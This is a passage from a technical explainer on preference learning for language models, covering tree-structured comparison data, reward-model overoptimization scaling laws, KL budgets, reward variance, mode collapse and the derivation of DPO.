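The structural function F summarises how much one response reveals about others, which differs between tasks. Each way of dividing all the responses into M groups of roughly equal size (each holds between half and twice an equal share) gives an average distance between two members of each group, measured using inductive bias edges only. F(M) is the smallest number for which some division keeps every group's average at or below that number. F(1), which Qiu and colleagues call I, is the average distance between two responses picked at random.

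F(M) is the average distance within a group when the responses are divided into M groups. If every response is close to some central one, F stays nearly constant as M increases. If the responses form a long line, F falls in proportion to 1/M. For diverse tasks, Qiu and colleagues assume F(M) = I·M^−α, with α between 0 and 1. If I = 100 and α = 0.5, F falls to 1 when there are 10,000 groups. For simpler tasks, they assume F(M) = I·(log M)^−α, and F falls only to about 33 with the same values.

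### Responses that share a beginning

In what Qiu and colleagues call a chain-based dataset, the language model writes every response independently from the first word to the last, as is usual. (The name refers to the unbranched text of each response, not to a row of comparisons.) In a tree-based dataset, responses branch off from shared openings. The algorithm takes a depth D and a branching factor B:

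1. Put the prompt at the root of the tree.
2. Pick any node above the bottom level that has fewer than B children.
3. Join the text on the path from the root to that node, and have the supervised model complete it.
4. Cut the completion into one segment for each remaining level, and attach the segments below the node as a new path.
5. Repeat until every node above the bottom level has B children.

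The finished tree contains B^D complete responses, and the dataset consists of comparisons between random pairs of them. The raters' answers don't affect which pair is compared next, unlike in the adaptive methods discussed later.

In the experiments, each node had two children and the trees were three levels deep, so a full tree had eight responses and 28 possible pairs. Four of those pairs share two segments out of three, eight share only the first, and the other 16 share only the prompt. If a dataset is sampled evenly from such trees, most of its comparisons are therefore between responses with no text in common.

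The program let a response branch only at punctuation, after a minimum number of clauses. It also varied the sampling temperature, since higher temperatures make a model's word choices more diverse. The temperature started at 1.4 and dropped by 0.2 at each level, with a small increase for text that resembled the neighbouring branch. This was meant to give varied openings and stable endings. In one resulting pair, both responses to a request for a strawberry smoothie recipe begin with the same list of ingredients and differ only in the blending instructions.

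### Which arrangement leaves less uncertainty?

With n comparisons between independently written responses, and all possible responses divided into M groups, a path between two responses alternates between walks inside groups and comparisons that jump from one group to another. Each walk adds uncertainty of about F(M). Smaller groups reduce the uncertainty from each walk but leave fewer comparisons per group, so a path needs more jumps, about log M / log(n/M). If the walks contribute most of the uncertainty, the best choice is M ≈ n/log n, which gives about log n / log log n walks, each adding about I·(log n / n)^α.

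For trees, the proof assumes that each large branch contains very similar responses, so that walks inside a branch cost little. A path then includes only two expensive walks, one from the starting response to a nearby branch and one from another branch to the destination. The number of expensive walks no longer grows with n. However, the branches are more thinly scattered, and each expensive walk costs about (log n)^α times as much as a walk in the chain-based case. The net advantage of the tree is a factor of

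(log n)^(1−α) / log log n.

The result changes if responses in the same group are so similar that walks between them add almost no uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the comparisons themselves, and many comparisons between the same two groups can average it out. Tree-based data still has some added uncertainty because its branches are thinly scattered, so the bound for chain-based data is lower by a factor of (log n)^(2α/(2+α)). The table gives the bounds on the average inference distance, omitting constant factors.

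| F(M) | Uncertainty within groups | Chain-based data | Tree-based data |
|---|---|---|---|
| I·M^−α | Large | I·(log n)^(1+α) / (n^α log log n) | I·(log n)^(2α) / n^α |
| I·M^−α | Near zero | I^(2/(2+α)) / n^(α/(2+α)) | The same, times (log n)^(2α/(2+α)) |
| I·(log M)^−α | Either | I·(log n)^−α | The same |
| Falls more slowly than any power of log M | Large | F(√n) | The same |

When F falls very slowly and the uncertainty within groups is near zero, the two arrangements again have equal bounds. Qiu and colleagues conclude that trees are better for learning diverse tasks from limited data.

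All the entries are upper bounds, so a method whose uncertainty is at most 10 may still be less uncertain than one whose uncertainty is at most 7. Qiu and colleagues prove no matching lower bounds, although they describe the result as a reduction in uncertainty.

The regime that favors trees also requires the task to become more diverse as the dataset grows, because it applies only while F(M), at the best choice of M, stays above a constant. For a fixed task with F(M) = I·M^−α, more comparisons allow smaller groups, so F(M) approaches zero and the bounds eventually favor chain-based data. This does not happen in the theory because it assumes that I grows with n.

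At the experiments' n = 20,000, the tree's factor is about 1.4 if α = 0.5 and 0.55 if α = 0.9. A factor below 1 means that the formula favors chain-based data, even though this is the regime where tree-based data wins for large enough n. With α = 0.9, the factor exceeds 1 only when n has more than a quadrillion digits. In the other regime, chain-based data has an advantage at n = 20,000 of a factor of 2.5 if α = 0.5 and 4.2 if α = 0.9.

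By a rough count of the steps in the proof, a tree has no advantage over chain-based data with 141 groups and 20,000 comparisons, whatever the value of α. Constants could change these numbers. There are about two comparisons for each pair of groups, so a typical path through chain-based data needs one jump and two walks that each add F(141) to the total. For a tree, the proof allows at most about 970 large branches at this size, and they are scattered so thinly that the two largest walks also add about F(141) each.

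### The experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested the two arrangements on conversation, grade-school mathematics and dialogue summaries. For each task they started from a supervised model with 7 billion parameters, built one dataset of about 20,000 pairs in each arrangement, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. They then used PPO to tune the supervised model against the reward model from each dataset. GPT-4 also judged the tuned models' answers to new prompts. In the table, each win rate is for the model named first.

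| Task | Chain vs supervised | Tree vs supervised | Tree vs chain | Length to annotate, chain | Length to annotate, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 72% | 78% | 74% | 427 | 316 |
| Mathematics (GSM-8K) | 57% | 65% | 63% | 325 | 245 |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% | 58% | 152 | 151 |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% | 301 | 237 |

The win rates form a small comparison graph. If each model had a single Bradley–Terry score, the two results against the supervised model would imply that the tree model beats the chain model about 58% of the time on every task. The direct comparison gave 58% for summaries and 63% for mathematics, but 74% for conversation. Evidently, either GPT-4's verdicts on conversation don't follow a single score, or at least one of the three win rates is inaccurate. The estimated size of the tree model's advantage therefore depends on which comparison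 one trusts.

Accuracy on mathematics problems also measures performance without relying on GPT-4's judgement. The supervised model solved 36% of the GSM-8K test problems, the model tuned on chain-based preferences solved 43%, and the one tuned on tree-based preferences solved 51%. The chain-based training data contained slightly more correct answers, so the tree-based model's higher score did not come from having more correct answers in its training data. These results are the strongest evidence for the tree-based method, though Qiu and colleagues report one final figure per method and no spread across repeated training runs.

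Another, simpler method used the reward models to choose training data. The conversation model wrote N responses to each training prompt, then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. With the tree-based reward model, the win rate against the supervised model kept rising as N went from 4 to 512. With the chain-based one, the win rate hardly changed. This difference matters because choosing among 512 responses requires finer distinctions than choosing among four. Larger tree-based datasets, of about 42,000 and 85,000 comparisons, gave even better results.

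Another variant included unfinished responses, which end at an inner node of the tree. Reward models trained only on complete responses did best. Unfinished responses give raters more pairs to compare for the same amount of generated text, but the additional pairs are apparently no more useful.

Annotators had about 21% less text to read with trees than with chains, with average lengths of 237 and 301. Leaving out the shared openings accounts for a little over half of the reduction. The rest comes from the tree-based responses being shorter overall, as they averaged 274 with the openings included. For dialogue summaries, the full tree-based responses were longer than the chain-based ones, and leaving out the openings only made the lengths equal.

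### Does the theory explain the result?

The theory concerns many comparisons of responses to a single prompt. The proof of the tree's advantage uses a tree with B² responses. For n = 20,000, that is between 20,000 and about 940,000 responses to one prompt. The experiments used at most eight responses per prompt, so their 20,000 pairs must come from at least 700 prompts. A reward model can still transfer what it learns from one prompt to another, but the theorem doesn't cover this transfer.

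Nobody measured the network either. Qiu and colleagues note that experiments could potentially determine its structure, but leave this to future work. So no one knows the value of α for conversation or mathematics, or whether F follows a power of M. The theory also predicts how certain a reward model is about responses that nobody compared, while the experiments measure language models tuned with that reward model.

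Other differences between the datasets might explain the result. The chain-based responses all used a temperature of 1.2, while the tree's temperature changed from level to level. The labelling also differed. For tree-based pairs, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the shared opening as part of the context so that the annotation would focus more on the remaining text. In Xing's terms, this may have raised the rater's attention. Better labels would improve the reward model even if the network of comparisons made no difference. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing GPT-4 complete responses in both datasets and using the same temperature throughout.

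Using GPT-4 as both labeller and judge is less of a problem for testing the theory than for recommending the method. When GPT-4 supplies the labels, the theory is about how well the reward model learns GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 is the right judge of that. But its judgments don't establish whether people would prefer the tree-tuned models, and only the mathematics scores give evidence of quality that doesn't depend on GPT-4's preferences.

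### What a shared opening removes

When two responses share an opening, the label is easier to interpret. If two recipes list the same ingredients, the rater's choice can't depend on the ingredients, so the reward model has fewer features to which it could wrongly attribute the preference. But a shared opening can also remove most of the difference in quality. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) cut short both responses in 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at various points and had a language model write several endings for each fragment. A reward model then scored the completed texts. The gap in scores between preferred and rejected responses appeared when the fragments were still very short, and grew more slowly as they got longer.

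Two responses that branch late in a tree may usually be close in quality. If so, a Bradley–Terry rater chooses almost at random between them, and the label carries little information. Trees therefore give up larger quality gaps to make it clearer which part of a response led to the preference. The network theory omits this tradeoff because it gives every comparison the same noise, however similar the two responses are.

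*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends nearly the opposite: raters compare responses to different prompts. Two random responses then differ in how good each is relative to other answers to its prompt, and in how good answers to that prompt tend to be. If both sources of variation have a standard deviation of 1, the typical difference is about 41% larger than between two responses to the same prompt. The paper shows that comparing across prompts makes labels more accurate when the quality of responses to each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution such as the normal.

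Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also help determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards without changing comparisons within that prompt. But even accurate labels of this kind may be of little use for tuning, which depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. A rater who correctly prefers a good poem to a bad tax answer has said little about which of two poems is better.

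### Large gaps against good connections

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two properties that determine how many comparisons a reward model needs: the gap in score between the compared responses, and how well the comparisons connect the responses with one another. They also show that when no set of scores fits the data, the standard loss is, apart from a constant, proportional to an average mismatch between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's predictions. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the dataset, so pairs that nobody compares have no weight. When preferences conflict, as in the cycles described earlier, the arrangement of the data therefore determines which of them the reward model fits best.

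Many pipelines now select pairs in a way that sets these two properties against each other. The language model writes N responses, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with a random one of the others or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. They begin with a simplified case in which the rejected response is an independent sample from the language model. If no single response is very common, the learned reward is approximately

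(N − 1) log q + a constant,

where q is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than the one being scored. This keeps the true ranking. It also widens the gaps as N grows. Between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the gap is 0.59 for N = 2, 1.8 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16.

The wider gaps come from how the pairs are selected, not from stronger preferences. Multiplying the rewards has the same effect as dividing β by the same factor, so a developer who goes from N = 2 to N = 16 without adjusting β lets tuning move the policy as far as it would with a KL penalty one fifteenth as strong.

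But a larger N leaves the responses less well connected by comparisons. Because each pair includes the best of N samples, both members fall in the worse half of the language model's responses only if all N samples do. This happens for 25% of pairs when N = 2, 6% when N = 4 and about one in 65,000 when N = 16. A reward model trained on the N = 16 data gets almost no direct evidence about how to rank mediocre responses against bad ones. As N grows, pairing the best response with a random one makes the comparison graph approach a star, in which every comparison includes a top response. Pairing it with the worst makes the graph approach a single edge between the two extremes.

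In these practical versions, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same sample, and the Bradley–Terry model generally doesn't hold exactly. For reward models with bounded scores, the result approaches that of the independent versions as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating text is the main constraint. To widen the gap between responses that the reward model will have to tell apart, they also suggest adjusting the sampling distribution so that many samples fall between them. Their experiments on synthetic and real preference data agree with the predicted effects of dataset size and the sampling distribution.

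InstructGPT's raters ranked all the responses in a set, and each ranking yielded a comparison for every possible pair. This links responses in the middle of the range through direct comparisons, but ranking a whole set takes more work than picking the best response.

### Later tree-structured data

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the comparison between tree-based and chain-based reward models. Later projects have used trees for other purposes, mostly to teach multi-step reasoning. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) introduced the UltraInteract dataset and trained its reward model on 220,000 pairs of multi-turn solutions and 240,000 pairs of single steps from it. It found that absolute reward values, which ordinary comparisons can't determine, made a big difference to reasoning performance. It therefore added a term to the Bradley–Terry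 loss that raises the scores of chosen steps and lowers those of rejected ones.

*TPO* (2024) tunes the policy directly on trees of reasoning steps. Its loss uses a ranked list of responses with reward values and adjusts the reward of individual steps. Both projects changed the training loss as well as the data, so their results don't show how much the branching contributed.

Qiu and colleagues point out that the chat interfaces of several large developers already produce conversation trees. When a user edits an earlier message, a new branch starts and the old one remains available. Developers could collect comparisons between any two points in such a tree. These trees would differ from the ones in the experiments, though, because people usually edit a message when they didn't like the answer, and the edit changes the prompt as well as the response.

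## How much of the reward signal reaches the tuned model

Tuning the policy on the reward model's scores also limits how much of the reward signal reaches the tuned model. The KL penalty restricts how far the policy can move from the original model, training uses only responses that the policy samples, and a policy that moves too far gets higher scores without producing better responses.

### Gains that rise and then reverse

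*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied that last problem using a reward model in place of human raters, because buying enough human judgements of quality would have been too expensive. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

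They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, keeps the proxy's favourite of n responses and involves no training. This gives a KL divergence from the original model of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d),

with constants a and b fitted separately for each method. Early on, the gold score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Later the negative term catches up. Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, while the proxy score is still climbing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

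Noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. As the proxy score rises, the true score should then rise half as much on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep rewarding it well past the point where it helps. InfoRM's distance measure is one attempt to detect such responses.

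More data and larger proxies both delayed the decline in gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods without a separate reward model.

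### A ceiling set by the comparisons and the KL budget

The 2022 curves came without a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which tuning amounts to choosing from a list. The rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Raters compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The original policy picks relevant responses without regard to reward, so it earns the average. The tuned policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the original may be at most K nats. Its average gain is then at most

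σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Let f be t times the reward's distance above average, for some positive number t. Rewards under the original policy are normal, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2, and

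t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest bound, a gain of at most σ√(2K). This explains the square root in the earlier curves. Shifting a normal distribution of rewards upward by two standard deviations takes four times as many nats as shifting it by one.

The part with M comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others is still the average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than choose the best relevant one. Let Z be that response's advantage over the average, or zero if no relevant compared response is above average. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t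 × advantage) over the relevant compared responses, and the average of this sum is at most 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and again choosing the best t limits the average of Z to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The table shows this data ceiling for two values of p, with the KL budget at which both parts of the bound are equal.

| Comparisons | Ceiling, p = 1 | Matching K (nats) | Ceiling, p = 0.001 | Matching K (nats) |
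|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 | 2.9σ | 4.1 |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 13.3 | 3.6σ | 6.4 |
| 3 million | 5.6σ | 15.6 | 4.2σ | 8.7 |

At p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by only 8%. Outstanding responses are so rare under a normal distribution that the best response in a list ten times as long is only slightly better. When each comparison is relevant to few prompts, the ceiling is lower, but extra data raises it by a larger proportion.

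Based on the matching values of K, Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow with log(pM), which means about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data. With a smaller budget, the policy can't move far enough to use everything in the comparisons, while a larger one lets it move further than the data can usefully direct it.

Their theorem does not imply that exceeding that budget is harmful. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected reward given the comparisons, so the expected true gain always equals the expected proxy gain. Moving the model further would then bring no benefit, but it would do no harm. The reversal that Gao and colleagues measured requires a worse proxy. Their results are also a reason not to use K from the table in a PPO run, since PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score.

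One arrangement of comparisons comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are very large. Raters compare every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, and the policy picks the best relevant one. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, raters can rank 774 responses this way. The best of 774 is on average about 3.2σ above the mean, compared with the ceiling of 5.2σ.

### How well the formula fits

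Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena's public data, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 responses to each, and split these into 300 separate pairs. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved at any strength of optimisation, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

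With noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation across the ten values of M tested for each proxy. With labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, a line in √M explained 80% and a line in M 57%, so returns clearly diminish as M grows. The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well as one in √log M (99.0% against 99.2%), and √log M had a statistically significant advantage over log M only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

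The fit supports the formula better than it supports the explanation behind it. The theoretical model assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. Under that assumption, the experiment's comparisons would be almost useless. No response appears in more than one pair, so a label shows only which of two responses is better, and a policy could do no better than pick any winner. The better of two random responses is on average 0.56σ above the mean, whether there are 600 pairs or 300,000. The comparisons would also carry no information about the test responses, which were new. Real proxies improved with more data because similar responses should get similar scores, which the independence assumption rules out.

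The experiment used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses to imitate ideal KL-penalised tuning, but it trained no policy. With n up to 8,192, best-of-n sampling reaches about 8 nats, so the test can't confirm a budget of 13 nats. Rewards also weren't quite normally distributed. On the four prompts the team examined, gold scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. A model supplied the labels, so mistakes that human raters share couldn't affect the result.

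### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training may not get near the ceiling on the best possible policy. Policy gradient methods such as PPO sample responses, compare each response's score with the policy's typical score on that prompt, and make the response more likely if its score is higher. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, these differences are close to zero and training hardly changes the policy.

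Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. In the A/B/C example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the variance for the reference model is 0.61. The policy might also give a fourth response, D, which is better than the others but appears only once in a million samples. A reward model that scores the four at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 2 ranks every pair correctly and uses the same range of scores, but its variance is only 0.000065.

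Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the variance, so in the example this lower bound becomes about 21 times as large. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks almost every pair is fast if that model gives a much higher score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. The second proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately and that gradients are exact, neither of which is true of a language model.

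Their experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the simplified setting. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, to define true quality. One of the reward models ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, so its accuracy was 100%, but its scores were closer together. True quality rose more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the Pythia model's own responses correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised true quality more than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, true quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall.

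After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow, so they illustrate the theorem better than they estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. In a test with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

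Variance also depends on the policy, so no reward model is best for training every language model. It depends on which responses raters compare as well. Reward models trained entirely on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.63, twice the 0.31 of those trained on existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The models trained on UltraFeedback were more accurate on that dataset (76% against 63%) but less accurate on the policy's own responses (59% against 66%). A developer choosing by accuracy on existing responses would have picked a reward model that was worse for training the policy.

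Compressing the reward model's scores preserves the full ranking of responses, but gradient training takes longer to learn from it. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

### About one bit per episode

Gradient training may also extract little information from each response, whatever the reward model. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates the amount at about one bit per episode, where an episode is one complete response with one reward at the end. In a basic policy gradient method, each update is the direction that would make the sampled response more likely, multiplied by the advantage, which is how far the reward exceeded expectations. The policy produced the response before any reward arrived, so the direction contains no new information about the reward function. By the data processing inequality, the update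 therefore carries at most as much information about that function as the entropy of the advantage, which is at most 1 bit if the reward is simply right or wrong.

Supervised training texts have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so a text of a few thousand tokens appears to offer thousands of times as much information as a one-bit reward. Schulman and colleagues point out that this overstates what the model can usefully learn from the text, because the loss measures the information needed to memorise it.

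Their evidence comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. They count at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. An add-on with 3 million parameters did as well as training all 8 billion. This result fits their estimate but is a weak test of it, because the add-on could store far more than one bit per attempt. They cite research estimating that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the add-on room for almost 19 bits per attempt. The add-on may also have been enough because the model needed only a small change to use skills it had already acquired in pretraining.

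An episode with a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and many carry less. When the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the outcome has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and when it always or never succeeds, the entropy is zero. A reward model's finer scores could carry more, up to about 10 bits per episode if training can distinguish 1,000 levels. But the reward model can't contain more information about the raters than their comparisons supplied. At the agreement rate of InstructGPT's raters, 300,000 comparisons carry at most about 108,000 bits. The 320,000 episodes of the mathematics run could in principle carry all of that at 1 bit each. In preference tuning, the labels may well limit how much information about the raters reaches the tuned model more than the gradient does.

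*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) also questions whether the number of bits per token determines how fast a model learns. If it did, supervised training on the responses that reinforcement learning produces should be orders of magnitude more efficient than reinforcement learning itself, and it isn't. A likely reason is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in a text concerns its exact wording, whereas a single reward can show whether a whole approach to a problem works.

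### Which responses disappear

Tuning can also remove responses that raters like. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how much of this loss is already present in the optimum π⋆. For any two responses,

log [π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β.

Because of the last term, a weak penalty magnifies small preferences, as it did the 51–49 split. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

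Suppose the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct proofs when a program gives 1 to every correct answer. The last term is then zero, so β has no effect on the ratio. If the reference model gives one proof 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy, however weak or strong the penalty is.

When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, they are equally likely at exactly one value of β. For A and C in the running example, that value is 2/log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 2.18. The policy favours A, which the reference model gives more often, when β is above this value, and C, which has the higher reward, when β is below it. At β = 1 all three responses still have substantial probabilities, so the title's claim applies only to some uses of a KL penalty. Developers sometimes reverse the direction of the KL penalty to preserve variety, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that variety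 depends more on the penalty's strength, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

In their remedy, the developer sets a threshold for a good response and adjusts the rewards of all responses above it so that the optimum gives them equal probability. Suppose B and C both count as good and β = 1. The method leaves B's reward at 1 and lowers C's from 2 to 1.41. The optimal probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.23, 0.38 and 0.38. This discards the raters' preference for C over B, and the average original reward falls from 1.35 to 1.15. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where any correct answer is acceptable than to tasks where degrees of quality matter. GX-Chen and colleagues report gains in both quality and diversity for language models and for models that generate chemical structures.

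*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, whose effect the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that a policy trained without a penalty produces each response with a probability proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, responses A, B and C would get probabilities of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. With rewards of 5, 6 and 7, they would get 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39, although both sets of rewards fit the same comparisons equally well. The method therefore needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't provide.

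Raters may add to the loss by preferring familiar-sounding text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models the reward as true quality plus α times the log probability of the response under the base model, the language model before any fine-tuning. If the base model is also the reference, substituting this reward into the formula for π⋆ raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, so reference odds of 15 to 1 between two equally good responses become 225 to 1 under π⋆.

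To check whether α is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both responses had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These values can't go straight into the formula because the estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. Equally correct responses may also differ in quality, since typical phrasing may be easier to read. The data support the claim that raters prefer typical text, but don't establish how much that preference reduces variety.

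The loss can be severe in finished models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread among several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in log probability exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one.

The models could still describe the distribution they failed to sample from, so some of the missing variety remains in their weights. Zhang and colleagues recover part of it, without further training, by asking for five responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and restored about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Direct requests for the name of a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas, but the probabilities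 the models stated were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus.

Preference tuning doesn't cause all of this loss of diversity, and the loss doesn't occur in every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the target distribution on some datasets. It also cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. When the loss happens during supervised fine-tuning, the reference model is already less diverse, so a stronger KL penalty only keeps the policy closer to it.

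## Tuning directly on preferences, without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the optimum of KL-penalised tuning, π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

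r(y) = β log [π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same in both, so the incomputable Z cancels. Replacing π⋆ with the policy π in training, and putting the result into the reward model's loss, gives

loss = −average of log σ(β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

This is the usual reward model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. That quantity is called the implicit reward.

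In the A/B/C example, tuning with β = 1 moved the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. They are spaced 1 apart, like the true rewards, and adding log Z ≈ 1.03 recovers those rewards: 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the gaps between the log-ratios double, and multiplying by β brings them back to 1.

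Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on the pair's weight, which is larger when the implicit rewards are more wrong. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

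### When the two routes end at the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and the two-stage pipeline give the same policy if four things hold:

- Both use the same comparisons, reference model and β, and both fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood.
- The reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.
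- Every optimisation reaches its optimum, including the reinforcement learning.
- The policy network can represent that optimum.

Neither the number of comparisons nor the choice of responses they cover matters. The second condition is harder to meet. It would hold if the network could represent any distribution over responses, because Rafailov and colleagues show that every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to the constant. Real networks are more limited. A reward model reads a finished response and outputs one number, while a policy has to build its implicit reward from one probability per token.

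A small departure from these conditions can greatly affect responses that nobody compared. Suppose raters compare only A with B. At β = 1, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy produces B 1.63 times as often as A, whatever probability it gives C. A reward model trained on the same labels has no evidence about C either. But if its score for C stays between 0 and 2, KL-penalised tuning will give C a probability between 0.13 and 0.53. The two methods are equivalent only if the reward model can also give C an arbitrarily high or low score.

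### Why should the detour help?

The equivalence makes the record of the two methods puzzling. The premises are these:
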